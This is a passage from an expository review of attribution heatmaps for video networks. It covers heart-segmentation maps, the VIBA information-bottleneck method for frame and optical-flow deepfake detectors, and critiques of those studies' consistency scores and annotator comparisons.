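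There are also two reasons to be cautious about the contrast between layers. First, the two inner sets of maps come from a single run, in which the network outlines one frame, while for the maps near the output, Noh and Chan ran the network again for each frame and joined the results. The inner maps therefore show what each frame contributed to one outline, and a distant frame need not contribute in the same way as a near one. Second, the inner maps are coarse, so a small shift on their grid can become a large one on the screen.

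The five-frame network's outlines scored at most 0.917 on the Dice measure of overlap with the reference outlines, compared with 0.910 for the U-Net. Noh and Chan value this similarity because it lets them compare explanations without a difference in accuracy. But it may also mean that the five-frame network used little motion, which would leave little for the maps to reveal.

They suggest comparing the maps with optical flow. That would show whether heat changes where the heart moves, but the U-Net's heat might pass the same test. Feeding the five-frame network five copies of one frame would be more informative, because any remaining jumps would have to come from a frame's position in the sequence or from the explanation method, not from the heart. Anders and colleagues found C3D's border effect this way, using frozen clips.

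### Separate maps for frames and flow

Another approach is to give appearance and motion to different networks and explain each one. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa, 2025) does this for deepfakes, videos in which software has altered a person's face or speech. A network called Xception examines ordinary frames, and a VGG11 network examines optical flow between neighbouring frames. The two networks detected deepfakes with similar accuracy, 81.5% and 80.0% respectively.

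The method, VIBA, finds out how much information can be removed before the prediction suffers. It mixes noise ε into the network's internal feature map R:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

Where λ is 1, the features pass through untouched, and where it is 0, only noise gets through. A search adjusts λ at each position to minimise

$$L + \beta\, I(R;Z)$$

where L is the prediction error, I(R;Z) is the amount of information that survives, and β sets how strongly the search favours noise. Positions that must keep their information become the hot regions of the map.

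The flow network never receives colour or skin texture, so they can't directly cause heat on its map. This is an advantage over a single map for a mixed input. But flow also shows outlines, which is why the image classifier of Ilic and colleagues could recognise many actions from single flow images. Heat around the mouth could therefore reflect an odd movement or the shape of the moving lips. To test this, one could rotate the flow arrows there and see whether the score falls, since rotation would change the direction of movement but largely keep the outline.

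The maps also describe two separate decisions, so they don't show how a single video model would weigh a strange texture against a strange movement. Because each flow image covers only two neighbouring frames, the flow network can't follow a movement across more than two frames.

Solopova and colleagues report that the maps are consistent over time, with a "temporal consistency score" on the fake videos of 0.86 for flow and 0.43 for frames. However, their printed formula adds up the highlighted pixels and divides by the size of the picture. If they computed the score this way, it measures the share of the picture that is highlighted, which would be 86% for the flow maps.

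That would change what their other results mean. If overlap is measured as shared area divided by combined area, two random masks that each cover a share a of the picture have an expected overlap of about a/(2 − a). This gives 0.76 for the flow maps, the same as the measured overlap between consecutive maps, and 0.27 for the frame maps, whose measured overlap was 0.82. So the frame maps were clearly stable, but the flow maps may have been no more alike than equally large random masks.

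The comparison with people is also weak. Eight annotators marked the most suspicious-looking regions in 27 deepfakes, choosing from six options such as the lips or the edges of the altered area. Their most common choice was among the highlighted regions in 17 videos for the frame network and 11 for the flow network. The full comparison used the annotators' three most common answers, and precision was 41% for the frame network and 50% for the flow network. If those answers covered three of the six regions in every video, picking a region at random would also give a precision of 50%.

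Closer agreement between the networks and the annotators would still show only that both flagged the same places as suspicious. Baldassarre and colleagues had a stronger check on location because they made test videos in which only the eyes, nose or mouth came from the fake, so they knew where the evidence was. Extending this check to motion would require fakes that differ from the real video only in how one of those parts moves.

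Solopova and colleagues consider the flow maps less intuitive than the frame maps, though they didn't test how well people could read either. Flow heatmaps have exposed at least one error in practice. *Analysis of Video Feature Learning in Two-Stream CNNs* (2019) produced heatmaps for both the ordinary frames and the flow in a network that classifies the swimming movements of zebrafish. The heatmaps revealed a "Clever Hans" prediction, in which a model reaches its answer through a misleading clue. Maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation were slightly fuzzier but showed the same problem.
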